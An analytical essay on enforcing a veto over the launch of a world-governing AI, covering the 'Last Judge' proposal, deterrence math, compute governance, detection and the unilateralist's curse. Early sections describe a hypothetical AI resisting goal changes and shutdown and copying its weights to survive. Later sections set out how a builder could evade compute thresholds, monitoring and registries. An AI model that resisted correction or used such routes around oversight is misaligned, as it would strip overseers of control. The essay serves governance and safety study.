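# Enforcing a veto on the launch of a world-governing AI when its builder could launch alone

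## What a pre-launch veto is and why a builder could ignore it

A pre-launch veto is an outside party's right to forbid the launch of an AI system after reviewing the system or the goals it will pursue. The right matters most for a world-governing AI, meaning an AI that would act on its own goals, without waiting for orders, and with enough power to shape the whole world's future. The builder, which might be a company, a state, or several states together, can run the system before the reviewers have finished. It can also launch after they forbid it, unless something stops it.

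This kind of AI is also called a sovereign. The term comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which sorts advanced AIs into types. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. This definition includes some modest systems, such as the summary's example of an AI that works at an office and never takes over anything. Writers who worry about launches use the term more narrowly. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, an essay on choosing goals for such systems, Thomas Cederborg and Chi use it for a clever and powerful AI that acts autonomously in the world, as distinct from an AI that follows human orders to do a limited job, such as shutting down competing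 AI projects.

Present-day AI models consist of weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough compute (AI chips and the data centres that house them) can run the model. Ordinary chips run whatever their owner loads onto them. So a builder that holds both the weights and the compute can physically run the model without anyone's permission, even if the law requires it.

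The launch may be hard to detect. Launching a world-governing AI means letting it pursue its goals in the world, which the builder can do from its own data centres without a public release. Its staff might have run the same model for months in tests and research before giving it a standing goal and letting it act.

A company can usually withdraw bad software the day after release, but this might not work for a world-governing AI. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting that goal, because it would then achieve less of it. For most goals, it has the same reason to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a self-modifying AI that maximises a constant utility function (a fixed numerical score for outcomes) will not let anyone tamper with the function. An AI able to govern the world could presumably also defend itself,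 for instance by copying its weights elsewhere. Its goals might also last. In discussing whether AI systems could stay aligned with their intended values over long periods, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that, with enough understanding of how to instil goals, designers could make systems that pursue an intended goal more single-mindedly than people do.

None of this is certain, because an AI launched too early might be weak enough to switch off. But reviewers can hardly assume that a system designed to govern the world will be weak, and a refusal that takes effect only after the launch may be useless.

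### The Last Judge

An early and much-discussed form of the veto appears in that same 2004 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, and then act where those idealised wishes agree. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. Working out such wishes is much harder for billions of people and the whole future than for one man and two boxes, and in section 4.2 Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the AI worked as designed and harmed people anyway.

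As a precaution, the programmers could look at the predicted outcome before irrevocably launching the AI. Or they could appoint what Yudkowsky called a Last Judge, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and could only approve or veto it.

The answer is so short because detailed corrections could let the judge or the programmers shape the future to their own taste, which Yudkowsky regarded as a way of taking over the world. His rule was: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Repeated refusals can also become a form of steering if the builder keeps offering new candidates, since choosing among $n$ candidates gives the chooser up to $\log_2 n$ bits of influence. Yudkowsky would have allowed the programmers about three tries, or 1.6 bits, and thought they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen, or four bits.

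A later article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a different reason to distrust a long run of attempts. If a project needed a dozen tries, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. It seems to me that this was too small a worry in 2004 and is a large one for any real review board, since a builder learns from each refusal what the reviewers can see.

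The worry applies to any real review board, because a builder can use each refusal to learn which flaws the board misses.

Yudkowsky doubted that a veto was a good precaution. "But should the past have a veto over the future?" he asked, and imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He thought any good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people in the present. A judge could therefore veto an outcome that later generations would be grateful for.

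The judge could also approve a bad launch. Bostrom discussed a similar preview, in which an AI describes what it will do before doing it, and *Superintelligence 15* explains why this may not help much. The AI can't describe the whole future in one conversation, so it has to summarise. If it has misunderstood human values and doesn't know how, it can't pick out the details that would make a person object.

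Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge would be necessary, and called one "nontrivial to set up safely". But in the questions and answers at the end of the paper, he specified that the judge has to say "Yes" before the AI goes ahead, so silence counts as a refusal.

All of this assumes that the programmers will obey the judge. They appoint the judge and hand over the decision, and they could take it back. The restraint on them is professional ethics, which Yudkowsky described as a duty not to be jerks. He did consider a selfish builder, a character named Dennis who thinks he ought to own the world, but he excluded projects run by such people before asking whether rival projects would have anything to fight over. That was reasonable in a paper about what a conscientious team should do, though it leaves open what others should do about a selfish builder.

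The Arbital article goes slightly further by sending the judge's 1 or 0 to the mechanism itself, and the programmers learn nothing more if the answer is 0. For example, the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0. The explosives keep the programmers from learning what the judge saw and being tempted to tamper with the result. They don't destroy anything needed for a launch, so a builder with a second copy of the weights could remove the check and run the AI. The article mentions setting up commitment mechanisms or checks and balances in advance, so that whoever later builds the AI sticks to the agreed goal, but it doesn't describe any.

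### Cederborg's argument

Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that working out what a powerful AI should aim at remains urgent even with an off switch of this sort. The paper addresses a version in which the switch belongs to an extrapolated person, a mind derived from a real human by adding knowledge and understanding. Several of its points apply equally to a living judge or a committee.

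The switch may fail. If the team launched only because it trusted the switch, the switch helped cause the disaster. Reckless people may also remove it because nobody has found a flaw in their goal and they believe that goal is objectively correct. Cederborg adds that the people who make the critical decisions may not be the people who worked out how to give an AI its goal.

Sensible people may disable the switch too. Suppose it keeps blocking the launch, and the team concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that it is malfunctioning. Meanwhile, a rival is close to launching an AI with a goal known to be terrible. The team may then take a calculated risk and force its own launch. Yudkowsky wrote that a "No" at any point before the final decision leaves humanity no worse off, but a team with such a rival close behind would not believe that.

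Cederborg spends most of his essay on a switch that works. In his example, the designers plan to extrapolate a man named Steve and give the resulting mind a veto, but they make a subtle mistake about what a human mind is, so the procedure starts from something that is not quite Steve. That mind knows it did not come from a human, so it feels uneasy about blocking anything that humans have begun, and it approves a goal that it can see is bad. Steve himself does not object, because he never saw the problem.

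As a safeguard, designers might require the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it. This can make matters worse if the procedure and the AI's goal rest on the same mistaken assumption, because the requirement then selects against the minds that would notice the mistake.

Cederborg compares off switches to seatbelts, which help a sane driver and endanger one who believes that a seatbelt protects against everything. He does not conclude that off switches are bad. I think his argument holds given its assumptions, and it also shows what enforcement can and cannot do. A veto that the builder could not override would stop both the reckless team and the frightened one. It would not help in Steve's case, where the judge says yes. Unless it also bound the frightened team's rival, it would hold that team back while the rival went ahead. When several parties can launch, the most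 optimistic of them may decide for everyone (the unilateralist's curse).

In their essay, Cederborg and Chi argue that builders with no rivals might also hurry. They imagine a coalition of governments with an AI that can shut down every competing project, so in principle the coalition has unlimited time. Its members might still hurry because an election is coming, the coalition is about to collapse, or a leader wants the matter settled before leaving office. A shrinking majority of voters might also hurry while it still had the votes.

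One reader of that essay expected the likely decision-makers, such as the US government and armed forces, to be extremely reluctant to hand over power irreversibly, even to an AI they believed shared their values. Cederborg replied that he hoped for such scepticism, and that the danger would arise when someone was able to launch, nobody could find a flaw in the proposed goal, and time was short. Another reader held that nobody should build a sovereign AI and that powerful systems should stay in secure research labs. Cederborg granted this for the sake of argument but answered that some designers might not be swayed by arguments.

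The point about reluctant armies has some force, but it is a prediction about certain governments and is weak evidence about a company or a leader about to lose office. The same reader also suggested that people who aim to build a sovereign AI have reason to keep quiet, since an announcement could provoke rivals to rush their own project or sabotage this one. If so, reviewers may never hear of the launch they have a right to forbid. Cederborg proposes finding flaws early and explaining them clearly, but he concedes that the people launching may refuse to listen.

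### The right to refuse and the power to stop

A binding veto stops the launch even if the builder ignores it. A contract, a statute, a treaty or the builder's own promise can give someone the right to refuse a launch, but the power to stop it has to come from somewhere else. A building inspector has the right to declare a house unfit to live in, but a locked door, a police officer or the prospect of a fine keeps people out. A veto on an AI launch can likewise be enforced by a physical barrier, by people able to intervene or by the threat of a penalty.

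**Prevention** means that the builder cannot launch because it lacks something it needs. One method is to use chips that run only with outside approval. Each chip would slow down or stop without an operating licence, which is a signed digital permission that expires. Another method is custody, where someone other than the builder holds the weights, the cryptographic keys or the computers. Prevention does not depend on the builder's motives, and it works even if nobody notices the attempt. It fails if the builder can get the missing item elsewhere or find a way around the restriction.

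**Interruption** means that the builder can begin a launch but outsiders halt it. Officials might enforce a court order or a ban by entering a data centre and cutting the power. A foreign state might use sabotage or a military strike. All of these require outsiders to detect the launch, choose a response and complete it before the AI becomes impossible to stop.

**Deterrence** means that the builder could launch and get away with it for a while, but would lose more than it gained. Fines, prison terms and threats of sabotage or attack all work this way. Law and force therefore each appear twice, because a court can order a shutdown or punish a builder that ignored the order, and an air force can destroy a data centre or threaten to.

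Deterrence has a peculiar weakness in this setting. Let $G$ be the value that the builder places on a successful launch, $p$ its own estimate of the chance of success, and $L$ the loss that others will impose on it. If the punishment is certain either way, and other costs are left aside, the builder holds back when $L > pG$. But a successful launch may remove the punisher. The courts and armies that were going to impose the loss would no longer be in a position to do so, and the punishment would fall only on a builder whose launch had failed. The condition then becomes

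$$(1-p)L > pG, \quad \text{or} \quad L > \frac{p}{1-p}\,G.$$

A builder that thinks its launch has an even chance of success will hold back only if the punishment for failure is larger than the prize for success. At 90 per cent confidence, the punishment must be more than nine times as large as the prize, and at 99 per cent, more than ninety-nine times. The prize is control over the world's future or, for a sincere builder, the rescue of everyone in it. No fine or prison sentence is nearly that large. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the builder most confident of success, even if that confidence is mistaken. Penalties for preparing a forbidden launch work better because the punisher can impose them before the launch, while it still has the power to do so.

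## What a builder needs in order to launch, and how long others have to stop it

A builder with a finished model needs four things to launch it: the weights, enough chips to run them, power and a network connection for those chips, and people willing to do the work. An outsider who could withhold any of these could use that power to enforce a veto. Such outsiders exist, since other companies own most of the chips on which OpenAI and Anthropic run their models. Whether they could stop a launch depends on how little it requires and how quickly it happens.

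### An invented builder

The following builder is invented. Its round numbers make it possible to compare one means of stopping a launch with another.

The builder has 100,000 AI chips, divided equally among four sites. Its finished model is a 2-terabyte weights file, and one copy runs on 16 chips. Once the builder decides to launch, it needs 72 hours to reach the point after which nobody can stop the AI.

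These numbers are modest by the standards of 2026. In May, SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. A file of this size would also plausibly fit on sixteen chips. By the specifications in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), sixteen of Nvidia's GH200 chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which is just enough to hold the model.

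One copy therefore needs

$$\frac{16}{100{,}000} = 0.00016 = 0.016\%$$

of the builder's chips, and the whole stock could run 6,250 copies at once. The file is also quick to move. Two terabytes is $1.6\times10^{13}$ bits, so at 10 gigabits a second a transfer takes

$$\frac{1.6\times10^{13}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 1{,}600\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 27 minutes. If the builder has half an hour's warning that one site is about to lose power, it can have the model ready at another.

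For outsiders who intend to interrupt the launch, the test is

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < 72\ \text{hours}.$$

The time available to stop a launch starts running out when the builder decides to go ahead, which may be long before anyone outside hears about it. If a launch takes 72 hours and a rumour reaches the reviewers after 60, they have 12 hours left to believe it, agree on a response and carry it out. They also have to stop every copy, including any the builder placed elsewhere beforehand. A barrier already in place, such as a chip that runs only with outside approval, doesn't require the reviewers to respond in time.

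Nobody knows how long others would have to stop a launch. They might have months if the AI had to hire people and build things before it was safe from interference, but only a few hours if it could break into other computers and copy itself there. Seventy-two hours is enough for an authority that has rehearsed its response, though probably not for one that must first work out who is in charge.

### Running a model takes far less than training it

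Most laws and proposals that control AI through compute apply to training. They set a threshold in FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform), and a developer whose training run exceeds it takes on extra duties. The threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53. A US executive order also used $10^{26}$ until it was revoked in January 2025.

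The invented builder shows that these numbers have little to do with a launch. The sixteen GH200 chips that run one copy of its model perform at most about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations a second at a standard precision. In 72 hours they perform about $4\times10^{21}$ operations, roughly 1/24,000 of the Californian threshold. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take them 200 years. All 100,000 of the builder's chips could finish it in about 12 days at their theoretical top speed, and in several weeks at the speeds chips reach in practice. If a regulator closed three of the four sites, the next training run would take four times as long, but the builder could still launch a finished model on schedule from the fourth.

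Some measures against training are designed to let models keep running. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss limits on how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Text passes through the slow connection easily, but the large updates that chips exchange during a distributed training run do not. This design suits a treaty against big training runs because ordinary customers keep their service. It would not stop a forbidden launch, since 128 chips could run eight copies of the hypothetical builder's model.

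Existing thresholds don't cover inference, which means running a trained model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British approaches and found that none attached an obligation to the compute a developer uses for inference.

But one copy might not be enough to govern anything. If the AI needed thousands of copies working in parallel to achieve its goals, the launch would occupy much of the builder's stock of chips, and closing three sites would hinder it. The AI might instead start small and rent or steal more compute as it went. So control over chips works best against an AI that is barely powerful enough to be dangerous, since a much more capable one could begin with sixteen chips.

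### Who could withhold the weights, chips, power or network

If the builder lost every copy of the weights, it would have to train the model again, which would tie up most of its chips for weeks. But nobody can withhold a file the builder already has, and taking away one copy achieves nothing if another exists. Others could withhold the weights only if they held them and the builder kept no copy.

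Outsiders have much more control over chips. The research organisation Epoch AI calculated that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, according to Epoch AI's data. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit) and Anthropic had a million or more. Google and Meta mostly own the chips they use, so no other company could cut off their supply of compute by refusing to rent to them.

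Anthropic depends on other companies for its compute, as its prospectus of October 2026 shows. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), the company has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, and rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. To depend on them less, it has built software that assigns work to different chips across its suppliers, and has begun to set up its own data centres. Even there, partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, while its signed leases that had not yet started came to $321.4 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

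Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, one of these landlords, warned in May 2026 that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such clause. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that, under the terms in SpaceX's own filing, either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, which is 30 times as long as the 72 hours in the example. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the earliest date for giving notice at January 2027.

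A frightened supplier could cut off the builder's machines before settling whether its contract allowed that. But every supplier would have to do the same to stop the launch. If four companies each owned one of the invented builder's four sites and three of them cut it off, the fourth site would still have 25,000 chips, enough for more than 1,500 copies. The suppliers also have mixed motives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, buy from it and compete with it, so they might hesitate to stop a launch they should stop, or welcome an excuse to stop a harmless one.

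Sixteen chips are also easy to buy. At the prices Rahman uses, a cluster of sixteen GH200s costs about $900,000, including servers and networking. A builder that expected a dispute could install one on its own premises months earlier. Suppliers could therefore stop a launch only if they all acted at about the same time and the builder had not already installed its own cluster.

Utilities, telecommunications companies and building owners own the power and network connections. Colossus 1's figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so each of the invented builder's sites would draw about 34 megawatts and one copy of the AI about 22 kilowatts. Cutting a site's power would stop everything in it once the backup generators ran out of fuel, but it would not stop a copy elsewhere, which a small diesel generator could power.

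Cutting the network is quicker. The AI would keep running, but it could no longer reach the outside world or send its weights anywhere over the connection. This might be the best emergency measure against a launch at a single known site, if someone did it within the first half hour. After that, the weights could already be somewhere else, and a person could carry 2 terabytes out on a pocket-sized drive at any time.

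### Why compute is becoming harder to control

Governments could try to act earlier by watching who trains powerful models, which would give them weeks or months instead of hours. Four developments make this monitoring harder.

Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below Europe's in a little over two years. Chips also deliver about 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the cost of a given capability falls roughly fourfold each year. Regulators can lower the thresholds, but doing so brings more and more ordinary developers under the rules.

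Training no longer has to happen in one place either. In the usual arrangement, thousands of chips exchange updates constantly over very fast connections, which requires a huge building that satellites and power companies can see. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine what they have learned, so they need to communicate much less. Rahman modelled a developer who uses such methods to evade a strict treaty, with no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s at any site and an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection between them. The hardware needed to exceed three thresholds cost:

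| Threshold | Source of the threshold | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | A proposed international treaty | 2 | $1.6 million |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The first two rows are more convincing than the third. The largest published run of this kind used $4.8\times10^{23}$ operations, about 200 times fewer than California's threshold, and Rahman extrapolated from even smaller experiments. Scattered hardware also produces a worse model for the same number of operations. In the third row, the model is only about as good as one from a well-designed run of $2\times10^{25}$ operations at a single site. The estimates allow the evader up to two years, which is reasonable if a treaty slows everyone else down, but someone looking after one of the 4,706 secret sites might talk in that time.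 Still, a serious company could easily afford the $31 million needed to exceed Europe's threshold.

The treaty proposed in that study would require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which Rahman calls the most restrictive limit in the literature. Sixteen GH200s count as exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so even under this treaty the hypothetical builder could run its copy on them without registering the cluster.

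Undeclared chips are a problem at any scale. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards because covert data centres may be hard to detect, and Rahman also counts registries among the best countermeasures. A registry can make a large secret training programme much harder, but it is less help against someone using sixteen chips. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, with perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation, depending on installation time. If a registry missed only one in a million of the chips sold, about twenty would be untracked, enough for one copy.

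Finally, developers can build a more capable model than a threshold was meant to allow without exceeding it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identified four loopholes of this kind:

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on specially chosen data. It was unclear whether the US order counted it. Pistillo and Villalobos found a measurable gain in general performance, of about 2 per cent, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, and recommended counting it above 15 per cent.
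- Model reuse means training a new model with the help of an existing "teacher". It can reach the same capabilities with up to ten times less compute, and neither the US order nor the AI Act addressed it.
- Model expansion adds untrained parts to a smaller trained model and continues from there. It saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute.
- Extra inference means letting a model do more work on each request, for instance by trying many answers and keeping the best. Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can make up for about 100 times less training. In mathematics and coding the exchange continues further.

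Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that the inference loophole would be popular, because the extra cost recurs with every request. That cost matters less to a builder that wants to launch one AI, because it has only one user to serve rather than millions of customers. If the extra computation could be done in parallel, giving the invented model 100 times its normal amount would take 1,600 chips, and even 1,000 times would take only 16 per cent of the builder's chips.

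They also described an "incognito" model. A developer trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to make a smaller product that falls below the threshold. The developer in their example wants the product, but a builder planning a secret launch would want the teacher. They note that whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether regulators look for models that stay inside the company. If regulators don't, the reviewers may not know there is anything to veto.

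### How outsiders would notice an internal launch

Suppose the reviewers do know about the model and have forbidden its launch, but the builder still uses it for research and launches it anyway. Outsiders have several ways of finding out, most of them designed for other purposes.

**Power use** is the easiest to measure, since facilities already have meters. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated power monitoring as ready for coarse detection of large AI workloads, but warned that it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and found no published study of how often it raises false alarms. An internal launch is even harder to detect, because one copy accounts for only 0.064 per cent of the power at one of the invented builder's sites. The builder can avoid even that small increase by running the copy on sixteen chips that were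 already busy with another job.

**Workload records** contain more detail. Cloud companies already log which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips. Ansari's hardware survey reports that software trained on such records identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, although nobody had systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise the work. But a launch looks like the ordinary running of a model, which thousands of the builder's chips are already doing, and not like training. Even a detector for forbidden launches that was right 95 per cent of the time would produce about 300 false alarms for the one real case if applied to 6,250 running copies.

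To tell the difference, a monitor would have to see what every copy of the model has been told to do and what it is doing. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of monitoring critical to many policy goals but difficult to achieve, because someone first has to know about all the copies. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling models in use. Fifteen rest on technology that some major provider already has in production. The mechanisms work when the operator cooperates and the users have low or medium capability, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty). Still, it is hard to dispute that monitors would be relying on records from machines run by the very operator they have to distrust.

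**Inspections** need no new technology. Ansari's hardware survey rates them as ready now, and Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count chips and install cameras. An inspector can discover a hidden cluster or a missing server. But inspections take a lot of labour and are not continuous. If inspectors made one surprise visit to the right site at a random time every 30 days, the chance that they would be there during a given 72-hour launch would be about 10 per cent, and they would still have to recognise that a launch was under way.

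A **whistleblower**, such as an engineer who saw the order to launch, could report it without having to infer anything from electricity bills. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check that others follow rules on AI. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues thought that states could probably circumvent the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but that whistleblowing was relatively simple and ready to use. They were unsure how well it would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

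The study covers uses of thousands of chips over several months. At the low end, 2,000 chips for two months comes to about 2.9 million chip-hours. One copy in the invented launch uses 1,152 chip-hours, about 2,500 times fewer. The technical methods are intended for much larger uses, so a government would be unwise to expect them to catch the launch. Outsiders are most likely to learn of it in its first hours through a report from an employee or a spy.

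### Staff who refuse

Employees can also refuse to take part, but the best-known case of staff power at an AI company shows that they may use that power against the people meant to provide oversight.

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and accused him of not being consistently candid with it. The board was entitled to do this without the investors' consent because it governed the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business. It gave Microsoft, the main investor and supplier of compute, almost no warning and gave the staff little explanation.

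Over the weekend, investors and employees pressed for Altman's return. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

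The directors lost in less than five days. If they had held out, they might have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees rebuilt the work on Microsoft's computers.

The case is an imperfect guide to a launch veto. The board was removing a person, and it never gave the public a detailed reason. Employees might have behaved differently if independent reviewers had published evidence that a particular system was dangerous. Many of them also stood to cash out in a pending share sale. And if staff and a supplier can save a chief executive, they can presumably also defeat one who wants to ignore a veto. Still, the case shows that a body with clear legal authority can lose quickly when the staff and the company supplying the computers oppose it.

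Staff would have less leverage over a launch than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, mainly because the builder would need them for less time. The threat to leave OpenAI was powerful because the company needed its staff for the next several years. A builder about to launch a world-governing AI needs its staff for 72 hours, and may not care what happens to the business after that. A mass resignation would matter only if it included the people needed to start the model and keep it running. In the invented example, this could be one person with permission to read the weights file and assign sixteen chips, unless the builder's security rules require several people to agree.

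A builder also needs fewer people now that AI does much of the laboratories' work. In 2023, losing 700 employees would have halted OpenAI. A laboratory whose AI systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments could carry on for longer with a small group of loyal staff. People still guard the doors and repair the hardware, and in rented data centres many of them work for another company, so the builder would find them harder to replace. But they may not know which of the thousands of computing jobs on their machines is the forbidden one.

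The AI systems themselves might refuse to help with a vetoed launch. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate an international agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would be a safeguard against a rogue employee who had to use the laboratory's AI as it was, but a much weaker one against the builder, which holds the weights and can retrain them. Ansari found in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, although controls outside it can survive.

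Staff who can't prevent a launch may still be able to report it, and a warning in the first few hours would leave outsiders most of the 72 hours to act. But the builder chooses whom to tell, and with AI doing more of the work, the builder can keep that group small and pick people who believe in the launch. Whistleblowing is least likely to work under those conditions.

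## How the chance of a mistaken launch grows with the number of parties able to act

The hypothetical builder had no rivals. If several companies or states can each launch a world-governing AI, the chance that one of them launches by mistake grows with their number, even if all of them are careful and want what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse and gave a simple model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

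"The Unilateralist's Curse" imagines scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create a variant that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences, or help someone build a terrible weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread. In a real case, mid-nineteenth-century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm. They multiplied into the country's most reviled pest, regardless of how many other landowners had decided against introducing them.

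### The model

Suppose that $N$ parties can each take some action, such as a launch, whose true value to the world is $V^*$. Each party estimates this value as $V^* + d$, where $d$ is its random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues assume that all the parties care only about the common good, that the action has the same value whoever takes it, and that the errors are independent and don't lean towards optimism or pessimism.

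Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is below $x$. If the action is harmful, $V^*$ is negative, and a party acts wrongly only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. The probability $p$ that a given party does so, and the probability $P$ that at least one does, are

$$p = 1-F(-V^*), \qquad P = 1-(1-p)^N = 1-F(-V^*)^N.$$

Let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let $V^* = -1$, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single party would then act wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one acts is 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent. The action goes ahead if the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high, even though nobody in the model is biased and the average of the five estimates would usually be close to the truth.

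The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. If bidders are unsure what an item is worth, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much. More bidders make this worse. Unlike overpaying at an auction, which costs the winner its own money, a mistaken launch harms everyone, including the parties who declined to launch.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of several reviewers can forbid a launch, the most pessimistic one decides, so a mistaken reviewer can block a good launch.

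### Five builders with a 5 per cent chance of error

For a veto it is easier to start from $p$ directly. Suppose a launch would be a disaster, and each builder independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. (The 5 per cent is invented, since nobody has data on such decisions.) The chance that at least one of $n$ builders launches is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n,$$

which is 5 per cent for one builder, 22.6 per cent for five and 40.1 per cent for ten.

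Now suppose that no launch can happen unless three of the five agree. At least three would have to make the same mistake at once, and the probability falls to

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5 \approx 0.12\%.$$

That is nearly 200 times lower than when any of the five can act alone, although no builder has become any wiser.

A veto that binds only one builder reduces the risk far less, from 22.6 to 18.5 per cent, even if its reviewers always refuse the bad launch, because the other four builders can still make the mistake. Binding a second builder lowers the risk to 14.3 per cent, a third to 9.8 and a fourth to 5. Binding the last removes the remaining 5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the first, because the early vetoes often stop a launch that another builder would have carried out anyway.

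If the builders are not equally likely to err, the reduction in risk depends on which one is bound. Suppose four careful builders each have a 1 per cent chance of error and a reckless fifth has a 21 per cent chance, so the average is still 5 per cent. Binding one of the careful builders lowers the total risk from 24.1 per cent to 23.3 per cent, while binding the reckless one lowers it to 3.9 per cent. A builder that volunteers for outside review is probably one of the careful ones, so a voluntary scheme could sign up four of the five and still leave most of the risk in place.

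The number of parties able to launch may also grow. *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, reports that open-source models have kept catching up with the leading ones within a few months. It describes this as the main way second-tier states get access to advanced AI, and expects the pattern's future to depend on whether the leading companies can stop others from copying their models cheaply. If fifty parties each had an independent 5 per cent chance of launching a disastrous system, the chance that at least one did so would be 92 per cent, so enforcement has to start while few parties can launch.

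### Shared evidence, selfish motives and stolen weights

The calculation assumed that the builders' errors are independent. Real builders read the same research, hire one another's staff and may well test their models in similar ways, so they could easily share a mistake. Suppose there is a 2.5 per cent chance that a flaw in a common test misleads all of them. Suppose also that their other errors are independent and just frequent enough to keep each builder's total chance of error at 5 per cent. The middle column of the table shows the results for this case, and the last column shows the results if every error is shared.

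| Who can launch | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One builder | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any of five | 22.6% | 14.4% | 5% |
| Any of ten | 40.1% | 24.8% | 5% |
| Any of five, with one bound by a veto | 18.5% | 12.1% | 5% |
| Any three of five together | 0.12% | 2.5% | 5% |

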